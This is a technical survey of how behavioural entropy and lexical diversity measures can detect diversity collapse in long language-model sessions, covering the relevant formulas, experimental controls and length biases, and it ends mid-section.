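# Behavioural entropy as a measure of diversity collapse in long language model sessions

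## What behavioural entropy measures and what counts as diversity collapse

Behavioural entropy measures how varied a language model's observable outputs are. To compute it, an analyst assigns each output to a category, counts how often each category occurs, and takes the entropy of the resulting distribution. The categories may be words, meanings, conversational moves (asking, advising, agreeing) or actions, such as issuing a command or calling another program.

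A session is one continuous interaction in which earlier turns stay in the model's context or memory. Behavioural entropy is most useful in long sessions, where a model can settle into a few repeated responses over many turns. This counts as diversity collapse when the loss of variety persists and goes beyond what the task or topic calls for.

### Shannon entropy and the effective number

The formula comes from communication engineering, where Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, used it to describe sources of messages. If outputs fall into K categories with proportions p₁ to p_K, the entropy is

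$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The quantity −log₂ pᵢ is large for a rare category and small for a common one, so it measures how surprising an output is, and H is its average over all outputs. Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero when all outputs fall into the same category and reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when all K categories are equally common.

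If a coder sorts the eight replies in a session into advice, questions, agreement and summaries, and finds two of each, the session's entropy is 2 bits. Each proportion is 1/4 and log₂(1/4) is −2, so each of the four categories contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits. In another session of eight replies, the model agrees six times, asks one question and gives one piece of advice. Agreement contributes 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.311 bits, and questions and advice contribute 0.125 × 3 = 0.375 bits each, for a total of 1.06 bits.

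Few people have an intuition for bits, and it helps to convert them. The effective number is 2 to the power of the entropy in bits: the number of equally common categories that would give the same entropy. It is 4 for the even session and about 2.1 for the lopsided one. Ecologists have long counted species this way. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) justifies the conversion on the ground that entropy itself measures uncertainty, while the effective number measures diversity. (Papers that work in nats raise e to the entropy instead of 2, with the same result.)

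The effective number belongs to a family, the Hill numbers, which *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) writes as

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

At q = 0 the formula counts the categories present. As q approaches 1 it gives the effective number just defined, and at q = 2 it gives more weight to the most common categories. The lopsided session scores 3, 2.1 and 1.7 at these settings, so two reports that give a "diversity" of 3 and 1.7 may describe the same eight replies.

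A single value also hides the shape of the distribution. Suppose a third session has four turns of agreement and four of advice. Its effective number is 2.0, almost the same as the 2.1 of the session in which agreement took three quarters of the turns. For this reason, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, read the effective number together with the share of the most common category. The measure also doesn't depend on the order of the responses. A model that cycles twice through advice, question, agreement and summary gets the full 2 bits, even though anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict the next reply. Conditional entropy, the entropy left in a response once the history is known, would be close to zero for a long loop of this kind.

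The choice of categories matters most. If all eight replies in the lopsided session are worded differently, counting exact wordings gives eight categories of one reply each and an entropy of 3 bits. Counting conversational moves puts the six agreeing replies in one category and the other two in one each, which gives 1.06 bits. Both figures are correct, so a behavioural entropy value is almost meaningless without its list of categories.

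### Three quantities that share the name

Behavioural entropy can be computed from just a record of what the system did. An early example is *Does Learning Imply a Decrease in the Entropy of Behavior?* (2015), which concerns a robot that learned through a series of policies (rules for choosing the next move). At each stage the experimenters switched learning off, simulated 200 further moves and computed the entropy of the states and actions they observed, without looking at the policy. The entropy of actions rose late in the series, when the robot was also earning less reward.

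Token-level entropy is the Shannon entropy of the probabilities a model assigns to every entry in its vocabulary before each token (a word or word fragment). It can be higher or lower than behavioural entropy. For example, a model might open each reply with one of twenty equally likely greetings and then always recommend restarting the computer. Its token-level entropy would be about 4.3 bits at the first word, while the behavioural entropy of its recommendations would be zero.

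The word "collapse" can refer to rising entropy as well as falling entropy. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) defines "functional collapse" by a sustained rise in next-token entropy above its baseline. In four of its six experimental conditions, entropy rose over roughly the first ten attempts in an episode and then stayed around 0.65 to 0.70 nats.

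Policy entropy is a diagnostic from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each and shifts towards those that score well. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, defines it over whole answers y to a prompt x:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can list every possible answer, so a practical version averages token-level entropy instead. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, average it over the tokens of each answer, then over the sampled answers and the prompts in a batch, and plot the result against training steps. In this literature, "entropy collapse" means that this curve drops as training proceeds. Their analysis suggests that entropy drops by default, because updates towards better-than-expected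 answers tend to lower it. A curve plotted over an ordinary session tracks a different kind of change, because the model's weights stay fixed and only the accumulated text changes, whereas during training the weights change from step to step.

High policy entropy does not guarantee varied behaviour either. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), Li, Im and Li trained agents on simulated household tasks and online shopping, and found that policy entropy repeatedly rose sharply and then subsided. In 1,024 runs sampled at different points in training, the fraction of sentences that recurred within the same response went up while policy entropy was high.

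In robotics and reinforcement learning, "behavioral entropy" also refers to a different, probability-weighted quantity. *Behavioral Entropy-Guided Dataset Generation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Suttle, Suresh and Nieto-Granda, 2025) first distorts the probabilities with a function from behavioural economics that models how people misjudge risk, then applies Shannon's formula to the result. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026) uses the term in the same way for robots exploring hazardous places. A literature search for the phrase will return many papers that use this other meaning.

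### From dull chatbots to the "Artificial Hivemind"

Researchers on dialogue systems were measuring diversity well before the current generation of models, mostly in open-ended chat. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, wanted to measure it in systems that book trains and restaurants too. The standard scores on their benchmark measured how closely replies matched human-written references and whether the system had met the user's request, but a system could do well on both and still sound formulaic. They argued that diversity indicates how natural a system would feel over longer periods of use, which is close to the concern about diversity collapse in long sessions.

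From 2022 on, users reported a different problem, mode collapse, in which models tuned on human preferences often concentrated on a few of the many acceptable outputs. The best-known form of this tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards the answers that raters prefer. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated online note, describes models that steered non-rhyming poems back into rhyme, could not produce random numbers, and gave much the same answer when users raised the temperature, the setting that makes sampling more random. It suggests that the problem persisted because tuning often improves the typical single answer, and the loss of variety shows only when someone compares many answers.

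Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, made that comparison on a large scale. They chose 100 open-ended requests from about 26,000 in real chatbot logs and drew 50 answers to each from every model. They turned each answer into an embedding, a vector that lies close to those of texts with similar meaning, and computed the average cosine similarity within each set of 50, where identical texts score 1. The main results cover 25 of more than 70 models. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, even though the sampling settings allowed considerable randomness. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, and two Qwen models returned the same social-media motto word for word.

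Researchers disagree about how much of this similarity amounts to collapse. As a reference point, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of randomly paired responses, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that any two sensible answers to one prompt share a topic, a format and a vocabulary, and so will score far above that. In the original responses, they found that pairs answering the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in the original work exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared topic, format and vocabulary don't explain all of the similarity. But nobody had collected human answers to the same prompts. A model that keeps describing time as a river may be faithfully reproducing human habits, since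 the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time.

The metaphor data also show that the effective number depends heavily on how replies are counted. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 replies. Some replies offered several metaphors. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23 across all replies but 1.86 among the 617 that gave only one, so I would not trust either number alone.

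### Narrow from the first turn, or narrowing

All those metaphors were answers to a single prompt in a fresh context, so they show how narrow a model is at the start of a session but not what happens by the fiftieth turn. Suppose one model has an effective number of 2 in its first eight turns and in every later block of eight, while another begins at 4 and declines to 2. Both end the session at 2, but only the second has lost diversity during it, and a behavioural-entropy curve can show that loss.

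"Mode collapse" is best kept for the narrowness that a trained model brings to every session, and "diversity collapse" for a sustained loss of diversity during a session. Published usage is looser. For example, *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) uses "diversity collapse" for instruction-tuned models that converge on similar responses, with no session involved.

A model's output can narrow without any training, because each reply becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model converse for 1,000 rounds with no set topic and no change to the weights. They tracked a normalised Vendi Score, which uses the similarities between items to calculate an effective number of distinct items, then divides it by the total number of items. The score fell by 0.020 (95% confidence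 interval 0.003 to 0.038) from the early to the late part of the runs. In a separate comparison, human discussions on Reddit scored 0.313 higher than model conversations matched for topic and length. The two figures come from different conversations, so their ratio means little. Measuring how much variety a session lost requires a record of its early turns, so the gap with Reddit is not enough by itself.

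Each session may settle on its own response, so that within-session diversity is low while between-session diversity stays high. Between-session diversity is the variety among independent sessions at the same turn. Pooling all the transcripts would then make the model look more varied than it is in any one session. If sessions with many different starting points end in the same few behaviours, both kinds of diversity are low, and researchers call those behaviours an attractor.

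A loss of diversity counts as collapse only if it is sustained and goes beyond what the task or topic requires. Some tasks require little variety. A user who asks for twenty product descriptions in one format should get twenty replies of one kind, and a programmer near the end of a repair may need the agent to do little except run the tests. The loss must be sustained because six agreeing replies out of eight could easily occur by chance.

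### Why the loss matters

When an assistant's responses lose diversity, a user who asks for a tenth idea gets the third one reworded. The consequences can be worse with an agent that keeps issuing the same failed command with small changes. It uses up time and money without testing another explanation, and the person supervising it may not notice because it describes each attempt fluently.

Diversity collapse in long sessions can also cause problems later for developers who use those sessions to generate training examples. Late turns may add thousands of examples but very little new material. *No Model Required* (2026) describes how, when successive models learn from model output, the entropy of the output can fall from one generation to the next and rare linguistic patterns can disappear. This process, called model collapse, involves retraining, unlike a collapse within one session, but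 training on repetitive transcripts could contribute to it.

The gap is easiest to overlook in evaluation. Jiang and colleagues built their collection from single-turn queries, which is reasonable for studying the narrowness of trained models. But a developer who relies on such a test before releasing an assistant meant for day-long conversations has measured only the first turn, and a model that scores well there could still repeat itself later in the day.

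## Setting up the sessions and the comparisons

To find the repetition that single-turn tests miss, a developer has to run the model for many turns with a person or program as its conversation partner. The choice of partner can change how much the model repeats itself, so a diversity figure applies only to the kind of session that produced it.

### Who speaks to the model

The cheapest partner for a model is another instance of itself. This arrangement, called self-play, needs no human participants and can run for as long as the budget lasts. It is a demanding test of whether a model can sustain variety alone, because nothing new enters from outside, but the results may not carry over to other partners. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between copies of one model and between different models. They located each final response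 in embedding space and found that a different partner usually pulled it towards the region where that partner's self-play debates ended. On average, Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Because role instructions can also shape a conversation, they repeated the self-play debates with neutral roles instead of a supporter and an opposer, and each model still ended in its own region.

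A simulated user, meaning a model told to play a person, comes closer to ordinary use. However, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 human participants and found the simulators too cooperative and too uniform in style, with little realistic frustration. A simulator that keeps thanking the model may therefore prolong a loop of repeated suggestions, where a person would probably complain or change the subject. Detailed profiles help somewhat. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), giving simulators profiles of users' knowledge and message style raised the correlation between their ratings of assistants and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 in maths tutoring.

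The simulated user's persona also affects how much a model repeats itself. In *PersonaScienceBench* (2026), where models worked with simulated researchers, a model returned to its earlier wording at a rate of 8.03% with one persona and 15.94% with another. An experimenter who uses a single persona can't tell how much of the repetition depends on it, so it is safer to use several and report the results for each separately.

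Recorded user turns make comparisons cleaner because every model and condition receives the same messages, but the user can't react to the model's replies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed recorded messages after altering the model's earlier replies. They limit their conclusions to those message sequences because a real user might have written something else. A longer replay is more likely to include a message that refers to something the model never said.

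Much of an agent's input comes from tools. A command that fails for the same reason returns the same error each time, so repetition in the agent's actions may partly reflect repetition in what it reads. The experimenter should keep the tool outputs to check for this, and should start every session with the files and programs in the same state.

The remaining option is to feed the model its own output. This removes the partner as an explanation for any narrowing, although few products work this way. A milder version occurs when a search tool returns documents that the model wrote. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulated this and found that questions whose first answers named more distinct entities were less likely to end in collapse (correlation −0.34). The correlation is modest, but it suggests that a test using only narrow opening questions could exaggerate collapse.

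### Length, number of sessions and fixed settings

Sessions should be at least as long as the model's sessions in actual use, and long enough to contain several windows. A 20-turn session split into ten-turn windows yields only two diversity values, too few to tell a steady decline from a single drop. The experimenter should also fix the length in advance, because if sessions stop when the model seems stuck, the late windows will come only from the sessions that stayed varied.

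Turns within a session depend on one another, so extra sessions usually add more information than extra turns. Kong and colleagues ran simulations of up to 1,000 rounds, with three sessions per condition. In a separate check with six sessions, the average standard error of their between-session measure was 0.033, compared with 0.066 for three. It is best to use several openings and to run each more than once. Repeats of one opening show how much chance contributes, but they can't reveal an attractor, because the shared opening might explain why the sessions end alike.

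When a session outgrows what the model can read at once, the experimenter has to decide how to handle old turns. The system can drop them, summarise them or retrieve selected ones from a store, and each method changes what the model reads of the earlier session. Kong and colleagues gave each model a buffer of recent rounds plus a searchable memory of older ones. A search that ranks memories by relevance can return the same passage round after round, so they also tested a version that excluded a passage for two rounds after it had appeared in two consecutive rounds. Neither this change nor removing the long-term memory restored diversity of meaning. Without the memory, GPT-4-mini used a larger vocabulary, but its diversity of meaning fell both within and between sessions. A test of a product should copy the product's memory scheme exactly, while a study of the effect of accumulated text should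 keep the full transcript and stop before it exceeds the limit.

Temperature and other sampling settings should match those in normal use and stay the same across conditions. Each opening needs more than one session even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable next token. In Kong and colleagues' simulations, sessions at temperature 0 still differed because each one gave the models new names and identifiers. Li and colleagues ran 60 of their edits three times at temperature 0, and only 43 had the same kind of effect (better, worse or none) every time. A temperature of 0 also removes most of the variation that behavioural entropy measures.

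The output limit matters because a longer reply has room for more ideas. If a 200-token limit cuts off most of the replies at the start of a session but few of the later ones, the early and late windows contain different amounts of text per reply. The simplest check is to count how often replies reach the limit in each window.

### Three ways to draw a sample

An analyst can collect successive responses along one session, responses at the same turn across many sessions, or repeated continuations from one saved history. For the third, the analyst stops a session just before, say, turn 50, saves everything the model can see, and has the model write turn 50 many times from that history.

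The samples can give very different entropies for the same model. Let Y be the category of the response at turn 50, with the same user prompt in every session, and let the history be everything that came before. Then

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid \text{history}) + I(Y;\text{history})$$

H(Y) is the entropy of the responses pooled across sessions. The conditional entropy is an average over histories h, each with probability p(h):

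$$H(Y \mid \text{history}) = \sum_h p(h)\,H(Y \mid h)$$

The last term, I, is the mutual information, which is the average number of bits by which knowing the history reduces uncertainty about the response. It is zero when the history makes no difference. Cukier (2026), in *A Conditional Mutual Information Analysis of Response Variety in Language Models*, uses a version of this quantity that holds the query fixed. The prompts should be held fixed across sessions here too, because otherwise the mutual information will include their effect.

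Suppose ten sessions have each become stuck repeating a different phrase. Each phrase makes up a tenth of the pooled responses, so the pooled entropy is H(Y) = log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, an effective number of 10. But each session's history fully determines its next response, so the entropy given the history is zero and the mutual information is 3.32 bits. The pooled entropy alone would hide the collapse. The table compares this case with three others.

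| Ten sessions at turn 50 | H(Y) | H(Y given history) | I(Y; history) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each repeats its own phrase | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 |
| Each picks at random from the same ten phrases | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0 |
| All repeat the same phrase | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five agree with probability 3/4 and otherwise advise; five do the reverse | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Pooling responses at the same turn across sessions gives an estimate of H(Y). Sampling repeated continuations of one saved history gives an estimate of the entropy for that history, and averaging these estimates over the saved histories of many sessions gives an estimate of H(Y given history). Subtracting H(Y given history) from H(Y) gives the estimated mutual information between Y and the history.

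Successive responses in a session can't be used to estimate either, because the history grows with every turn. They show how much variety a user meets over a stretch of conversation, which is often what a developer wants to know. However, a predictable cycle of different replies still scores as varied.

*Controllable Spoken Dialogue Generation* (2026), which describes training a conversation partner for schoolchildren learning English, makes a similar distinction. The training rewards variety across sessions at the first turn, where mode collapse is likely, and variety over time at later turns, where the model tends to repeat what is already in the conversation.

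*Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that restoring a saved state and drawing fresh continuations gives an unbiased estimate of the average, for that state, of any statistic chosen beforehand. This result applies to the proportion of replies in a given category but not to entropy, which is a curved function of those proportions and which small samples tend to underestimate. It is better to choose the branching turns before reading the transcripts, because branching only where a transcript looks repetitive gives results for those moments rather than for the session as a whole.

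For agents, the saved state must include more than text. Before each user turn, *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves the conversation, the state of the agent and its tools, the simulator's context and the random seed, so that it can try different user replies from the same point. An experimenter measuring the agent's own variety would instead keep the user's reply fixed and change the seed, because reusing the saved seed could reproduce the original response.

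### Taking the history away

Entropy could fall over a session for reasons other than the accumulated history. For example, the later prompts may allow fewer good answers. The history-removed control tests this by giving the model the same prompts without the earlier turns. If the responses to the late prompts are just as narrow without the history, the prompts alone can explain the narrowness.

Hao (2026), in *Semantic Variability of LLM-Generated Replies Across LLMs*, made this comparison for single replies, using 61 messages from late in online conversations between pairs of people solving science problems together. Four models each wrote 100 replies to each message with the preceding chat in context and another 100 without it. Hao then measured the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the replies in each set.

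Including the history can change what a model replies without making its replies much more or less varied. Average similarity ranged from 0.751 to 0.780 across the four models without history and from 0.715 to 0.795 with it. In a statistical model of the results, history lowered the similarity of GPT-4o mini's replies by about 0.04, while the summed coefficients for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini give increases of about 0.01. But the content changed considerably, since replies written with the history had a median similarity of only 0.40 to 0.45 to replies written without it.

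The study does not settle what happens in long sessions with a model, because the history was a chat between two people and each model wrote only one turn, so repetition could not build up. Comparisons between the models also need care because Hao could set the temperature (to 0.7) only for GPT-4o mini, but this does not affect the comparison of each model with itself.

Removing the whole history can change the task. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that only 36.4% of user turns after the first in real chat logs were self-contained. A model can't sensibly answer "make the second one shorter" without the history, and its requests for clarification would make a poor baseline. An experimenter can restrict the control to self-contained prompts, or keep the user's messages and remove only the model's replies. Huang and colleagues also tried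 replacing each reply with a placeholder or a one-sentence summary. They found that keeping full replies in the context could lead a model to rehash them, and that using summaries reduced the median response length by roughly 25%. Since shorter responses can affect a diversity score, the comparison should allow for length.

These replacements also shorten the context, which could change the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues checked for this by replacing each earlier reply with either a single "Acknowledged" or the same word repeated to match the original reply's word count. In the 264 conversations that had both versions, task scores rose by 0.069 and 0.068 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1, so the shorter context did not explain the improvement. They measured task performance, however, and diversity might respond differently. A context full of one repeated word could also encourage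 the repetition under study, so varied but irrelevant text of the same length would be a safer filler.

They also replaced one reply at a time and let the model rewrite everything after it. In a study of diversity, this method could show whether a particular early reply started a loop. If the experimenter replaces the reply where the repeated phrase first occurred and the loop still appears, that reply was not necessary for the loop.

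### Shuffled and borrowed histories

Shuffling keeps the content of a session but destroys its order. *Understanding confounding effects in linguistic coordination* (2014) used shuffling to test whether people match the length of each other's turns, or only appear to because some conversations have longer turns throughout. Shuffling the turns within each dialogue significantly reduced the mutual information between the speakers' turn lengths, so part of the match depended on who was replying to what.

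*The More Similar, the Better?* (2023) applied the same idea to the meaning of what couples said, comparing each conversation with 1,000 shuffled versions. In pleasant conversations, every couple's turns were more similar in their real order than in any shuffled version. In conversations about a conflict, this held for 41 of 49 couples. The other eight had fewer pairs of turns to compare (30 on average, against 77). A short session can therefore fail a shuffle test for lack of data.

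Researchers can shuffle a model's session in two ways. The first is to reorder the turns in the finished transcript many times, recomputing the entropy of each window each time. This shows how large a fall in entropy from early to late windows would arise if the order of the turns made no difference. The turns must be shuffled across the whole session, because reordering them within a window doesn't change its entropy. The second is to give the model a shuffled history and have it write the next response. If its responses are as narrow as with the real history, the order of events isn't needed to explain the narrowing, and the accumulated text may be enough.

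Replacing a session's history with one from another session tests whether the particular conversation matters or whether any long conversation on the topic would have the same effect. In the ten-session example, if the model in session A receives session B's history, it should start repeating session B's phrase. If it keeps repeating session A's phrase, the experimenter should look for a cause outside the visible history, such as a stored memory that carried over.

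Existing transcripts allow a weaker version of this test. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) studied games in which one player describes an item so that the other can pick it out. It paired rounds from two different real conversations that involved the same item at a similar stage of the game. If the wording matches as well in these artificial pairs as in the real ones, the players' shared history is not needed to explain the match. The paper calls this a diagnostic check and not a causal test, because it doesn't change what the players saw. The matching was also imperfect, because the artificial pairs of model conversations had 14.7% fewer turns per round than the real ones.

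### Human conversations as a baseline

People narrow their language in conversation too. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025) analysed 650 telephone conversations and found that speakers adapted their sentence structure to each other. Some loss of variety is therefore normal, and a study should compare a model's decline with the decline in human conversations on the same topic.

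The amount of text also has to match, because longer samples usually contain more distinct words and ideas. Kong and colleagues matched it when they compared their simulations with Reddit threads. More speakers also bring a wider range of interests, so a two-person chat is a fairer comparison for an assistant with one user than a thread with forty contributors.

A matched human baseline rules out the explanation that any conversation on this topic would narrow as much by this length. It can't show that the history caused the model's narrowing, because people and models differ in many other ways. The experimenter still needs to change the model's history to test that.

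### What to log

Another researcher can repeat the measurement only with a fairly complete record:

- the exact version of every model, including simulated users and any model that sorts responses into categories, with the dates of the runs
- all system prompts, personas, opening messages and tool descriptions, and the rule for ending a session
- the temperature, other sampling settings, output limit and random seeds, with a note of any setting the provider would not let the experimenter choose
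- the full input to the model at each turn, after any truncation, summary or retrieval
- the raw text of every response, with a mark on those that reached the output limit
- the state of the tools at every point from which continuations start
- every session that failed or that the analyst left out, with the reason

The raw text is the most important thing to share, because it lets others apply different categories to the same responses. Providers also update and retire models, so after a year or two the transcripts may be all that anyone can examine. Sharing code helps too, and Kong and colleagues archived a fixed version of theirs and printed their prompts in full.

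Li and colleagues planned 3,135 multi-turn conversations and obtained 3,033 with readable records and valid scores. They treated incomplete requests as missing data rather than model failures. That is reasonable when a connection breaks, but a session that ends in empty or unreadable replies may be the most collapsed of all, and excluding it would make the model look more varied than it was.

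## Measuring variety in wording

You can measure variety in wording by counting from a session's raw text, without an embedding model or a judge. The first decision is what to count as a word. The examples below ignore capitals and punctuation, and "token" here means one word. Different names, prices or times can make one formulaic reply look like two, as with "the 9:15 train" and "the 10:40 train". Nekvinda and Dušek replaced such details with placeholders before measuring diversity.

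### One exchange, several answers

Suppose a user's laptop can't connect to the internet and none of the assistant's suggestions work. The assistant first replies "Restart the router, then try again", then "Move closer and check your password". The third and fourth replies repeat these word for word. The fifth repeats the first, and the sixth is "Restart the router and try again". The seventh and eighth, "Switch the router off and on" and "Unplug it for about ten seconds", give the same advice in new words. Each reply has six words, so a window of two replies has twelve.

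| Replies | What the assistant does | Word entropy (bits) | Distinct words | Distinct bigrams | ROUGE-L | New words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Makes two suggestions | 3.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 12 |
| 3–4 | Repeats both exactly | 3.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 5–6 | Makes one suggestion twice, changing one word | 2.75 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 7–8 | Makes the same suggestion twice in new words | 3.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 9 |

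To calculate word entropy, the analyst pools all the words in a window, treats each different word as a category and applies Shannon's formula to the proportions. In replies 1–2, each of the twelve words occurs once, so the entropy is log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits. In replies 5–6, five words occur twice and two occur once, which gives 2.75 bits. Word entropy depends only on proportions, so exact copying can leave it unchanged. If the analyst pools replies 1–4 into one window, every count doubles but the proportions stay the same, so the entropy is still 3.58 bits even though half the text is a copy.

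Distinct-n is the fraction of n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that are different from one another:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

For the pooled replies 1–4, distinct-1 and distinct-2 both fall to 0.5, so this measure responds to copying if the window is long enough to include both copies. Longer n-grams match by chance less often, but changing a single word can stop several of them from matching. Reply 6 shares no 4-gram with any earlier reply because all three of its 4-grams contain the changed word.

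*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) uses this measure to detect the onset of repetition. It slides a 32-word window along the transcript in steps of 16 words and marks a window as repetitive when at least 30% of its 4-grams are repeats. Two repetitive windows in a row count as the onset. In the paper's sample outputs, a phrase recurred at most twice when the share of repeats was below the threshold, and three times when it was at the threshold. The rule suits short loops, but it would miss a model that repeats a 60-word paragraph, because no window can contain both copies.

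The apparent size of a difference also depends on the measure. In Nekvinda and Dušek's comparison of booking systems, the human replies contained 80 times as many different trigrams as those of the least varied system (25,212 against 315). Word entropy was 7.21 bits for the human replies and 5.46 bits for the system's. These values correspond to effective numbers of 148 and 44 words, a ratio of about three.

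### Overlap with earlier replies

ROUGE-L measures overlap through the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n, one common form of the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Replies 5 and 6 share five words in order, so they score 10/12, or 0.83. Every consecutive pair in replies 1–4 scores 0, even though the assistant is looping. Comparing each reply with all earlier ones and keeping the highest score would reveal the loop, since replies 3 and 4 would then each score 1.

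However, later replies have more earlier text to match by chance. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) notes this upward bias in a similar measure, the fraction of a turn's 4-grams that occurred in any earlier turn, and reports values for an unmodified model for comparison. Another solution is to compare each reply with a fixed number of earlier ones, such as the last ten.

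Word overlap between turns can be a sign of continuity, because a relevant answer often reuses words from the previous message. *AgenticAI-DialogGen* (2026) uses ROUGE scores between consecutive turns for this purpose. To detect repetition, an analyst should compare the model's reply only with its own earlier replies. Even this comparison measures only wording. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) found more word overlap between consecutive supportive replies from models than from people, but the overlap scores did not show whether a supporter kept making the same conversational move.

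Cumulative vocabulary is the number of different words the model has used since the session began:

$$L_w = \left|\bigcup_{t=1}^{w} U_t\right|$$

Here U_t is the set of words in window t. In the invented exchange, the successive totals are 12, 12, 12 and 21. This is the only measure in the table that distinguishes the exact repeats in replies 3–4 from the original suggestions. However, it then adds nine new words for advice the assistant has already given four times. The same happened on a larger scale in the simulations by Kong and colleagues, where vocabulary kept growing while meaning narrowed.

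### The length problem

All these comparisons used windows of twelve words. Real replies vary in length, and a longer text contains more different words even when the model's behaviour has not changed. Heaps' law describes this growth:

$$V(n) = K n^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

Heaps' law, V(n) = Kn^β, describes how vocabulary grows with the length of a text. V(n) is the number of different words in the first n tokens, and K and β are constants fitted to the text. In *CORE*, Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the law to 5,760 ten-turn dialogues between language models. The mean exponent β was about 0.60 in both cooperative and competitive settings and 0.64 in casual conversation. One pairing of models had an exponent of 1.01, above the law's upper limit of 1, so fits to short dialogues need some caution.

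Suppose β is 0.6 and a model's first 1,000 tokens contain 300 different words. After 10,000 tokens, the law predicts 300 × 10^0.6, or about 1,194. Vocabulary grows about fourfold, while the ratio of different words to total words drops from 0.30 to 0.12. Pooled word entropy also tends to rise with length, because longer samples include more rare words. Someone who compares a short early window with a long late one could therefore report growth or collapse, depending on the measure, even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

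The exponent should come from the model under study. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) trained a network on *The Wall Street Journal* and found that vocabulary grew slightly faster in its output than in the newspaper. *Heaps' Law in GPT-Neo Large Language Model Emulated Corpora* (2023) found the same when GPT-Neo models imitated medical abstracts. The faster growth came mainly from the many words the models used only once. A baseline from human writing would make such models look more inventive than they are.

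Length also distorts comparisons between systems. In Nekvinda and Dušek's tests, SOLOIST produced more different trigrams than AuGPT (7,923 against 5,843), but its turns were 43% longer. On equal segments of 50 tokens, AuGPT had the higher ratio of different words, 0.70 against 0.66. Ratio measures have the opposite bias, favouring shorter texts. Of the six models compared in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), the one that wrote the longest news summaries had the lowest n-gram diversity. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) points out that instruction-tuned models tend to write longer answers than their base versions. A ratio can therefore make tuning look more harmful to diversity than it is.

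*Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) proposes a correction. It divides the number of different words, N, by the number expected from C random draws out of a vocabulary of V equally common words:

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

This score still depends on length when the window is small compared with the vocabulary, although *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as independent of length. With V at 30,000, the formula gives an expected count of about 984 different words in 1,000 tokens and 8,504 in 10,000. The corrected score in the Heaps example still falls from 0.31 to 0.14. The corrected score was stable in the original tests, but those used sets of 2,000 responses, far more text than most session windows contain.

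Cutting the transcript into windows with equal numbers of tokens is safer. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* did a rough version of this by truncating every summary to the length of the shortest, but warned that this is impractical for a public leaderboard because each new system may force everyone to recalculate. That is a minor problem for an analyst who has all the transcripts. Equal windows may still contain different numbers of replies, so the results should also include the number of replies per window.

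Window size can reverse the apparent direction of change. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) trained a small model, GPT-2, on its own output for nine generations. In texts of matched length, the last generation used 43% fewer distinct words than the original model. But within 100-word windows, the ratio of distinct words to total words rose from 0.746 to 0.841. Rare words were disappearing while common ones became less dominant, and a 100-word window mostly reflects how often the common ones recur. This happened during training, but the same could occur in a session, which is a reason to calculate the ratio for both short and long windows.

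Cumulative vocabulary needs a different remedy, because the text behind it grows by definition. Kong and colleagues compared it with the vocabulary expected if the model had drawn words at random with the frequencies of the whole session:

$$E[V(n)] = \sum_w \left[1-(1-p(w))^n\right]$$

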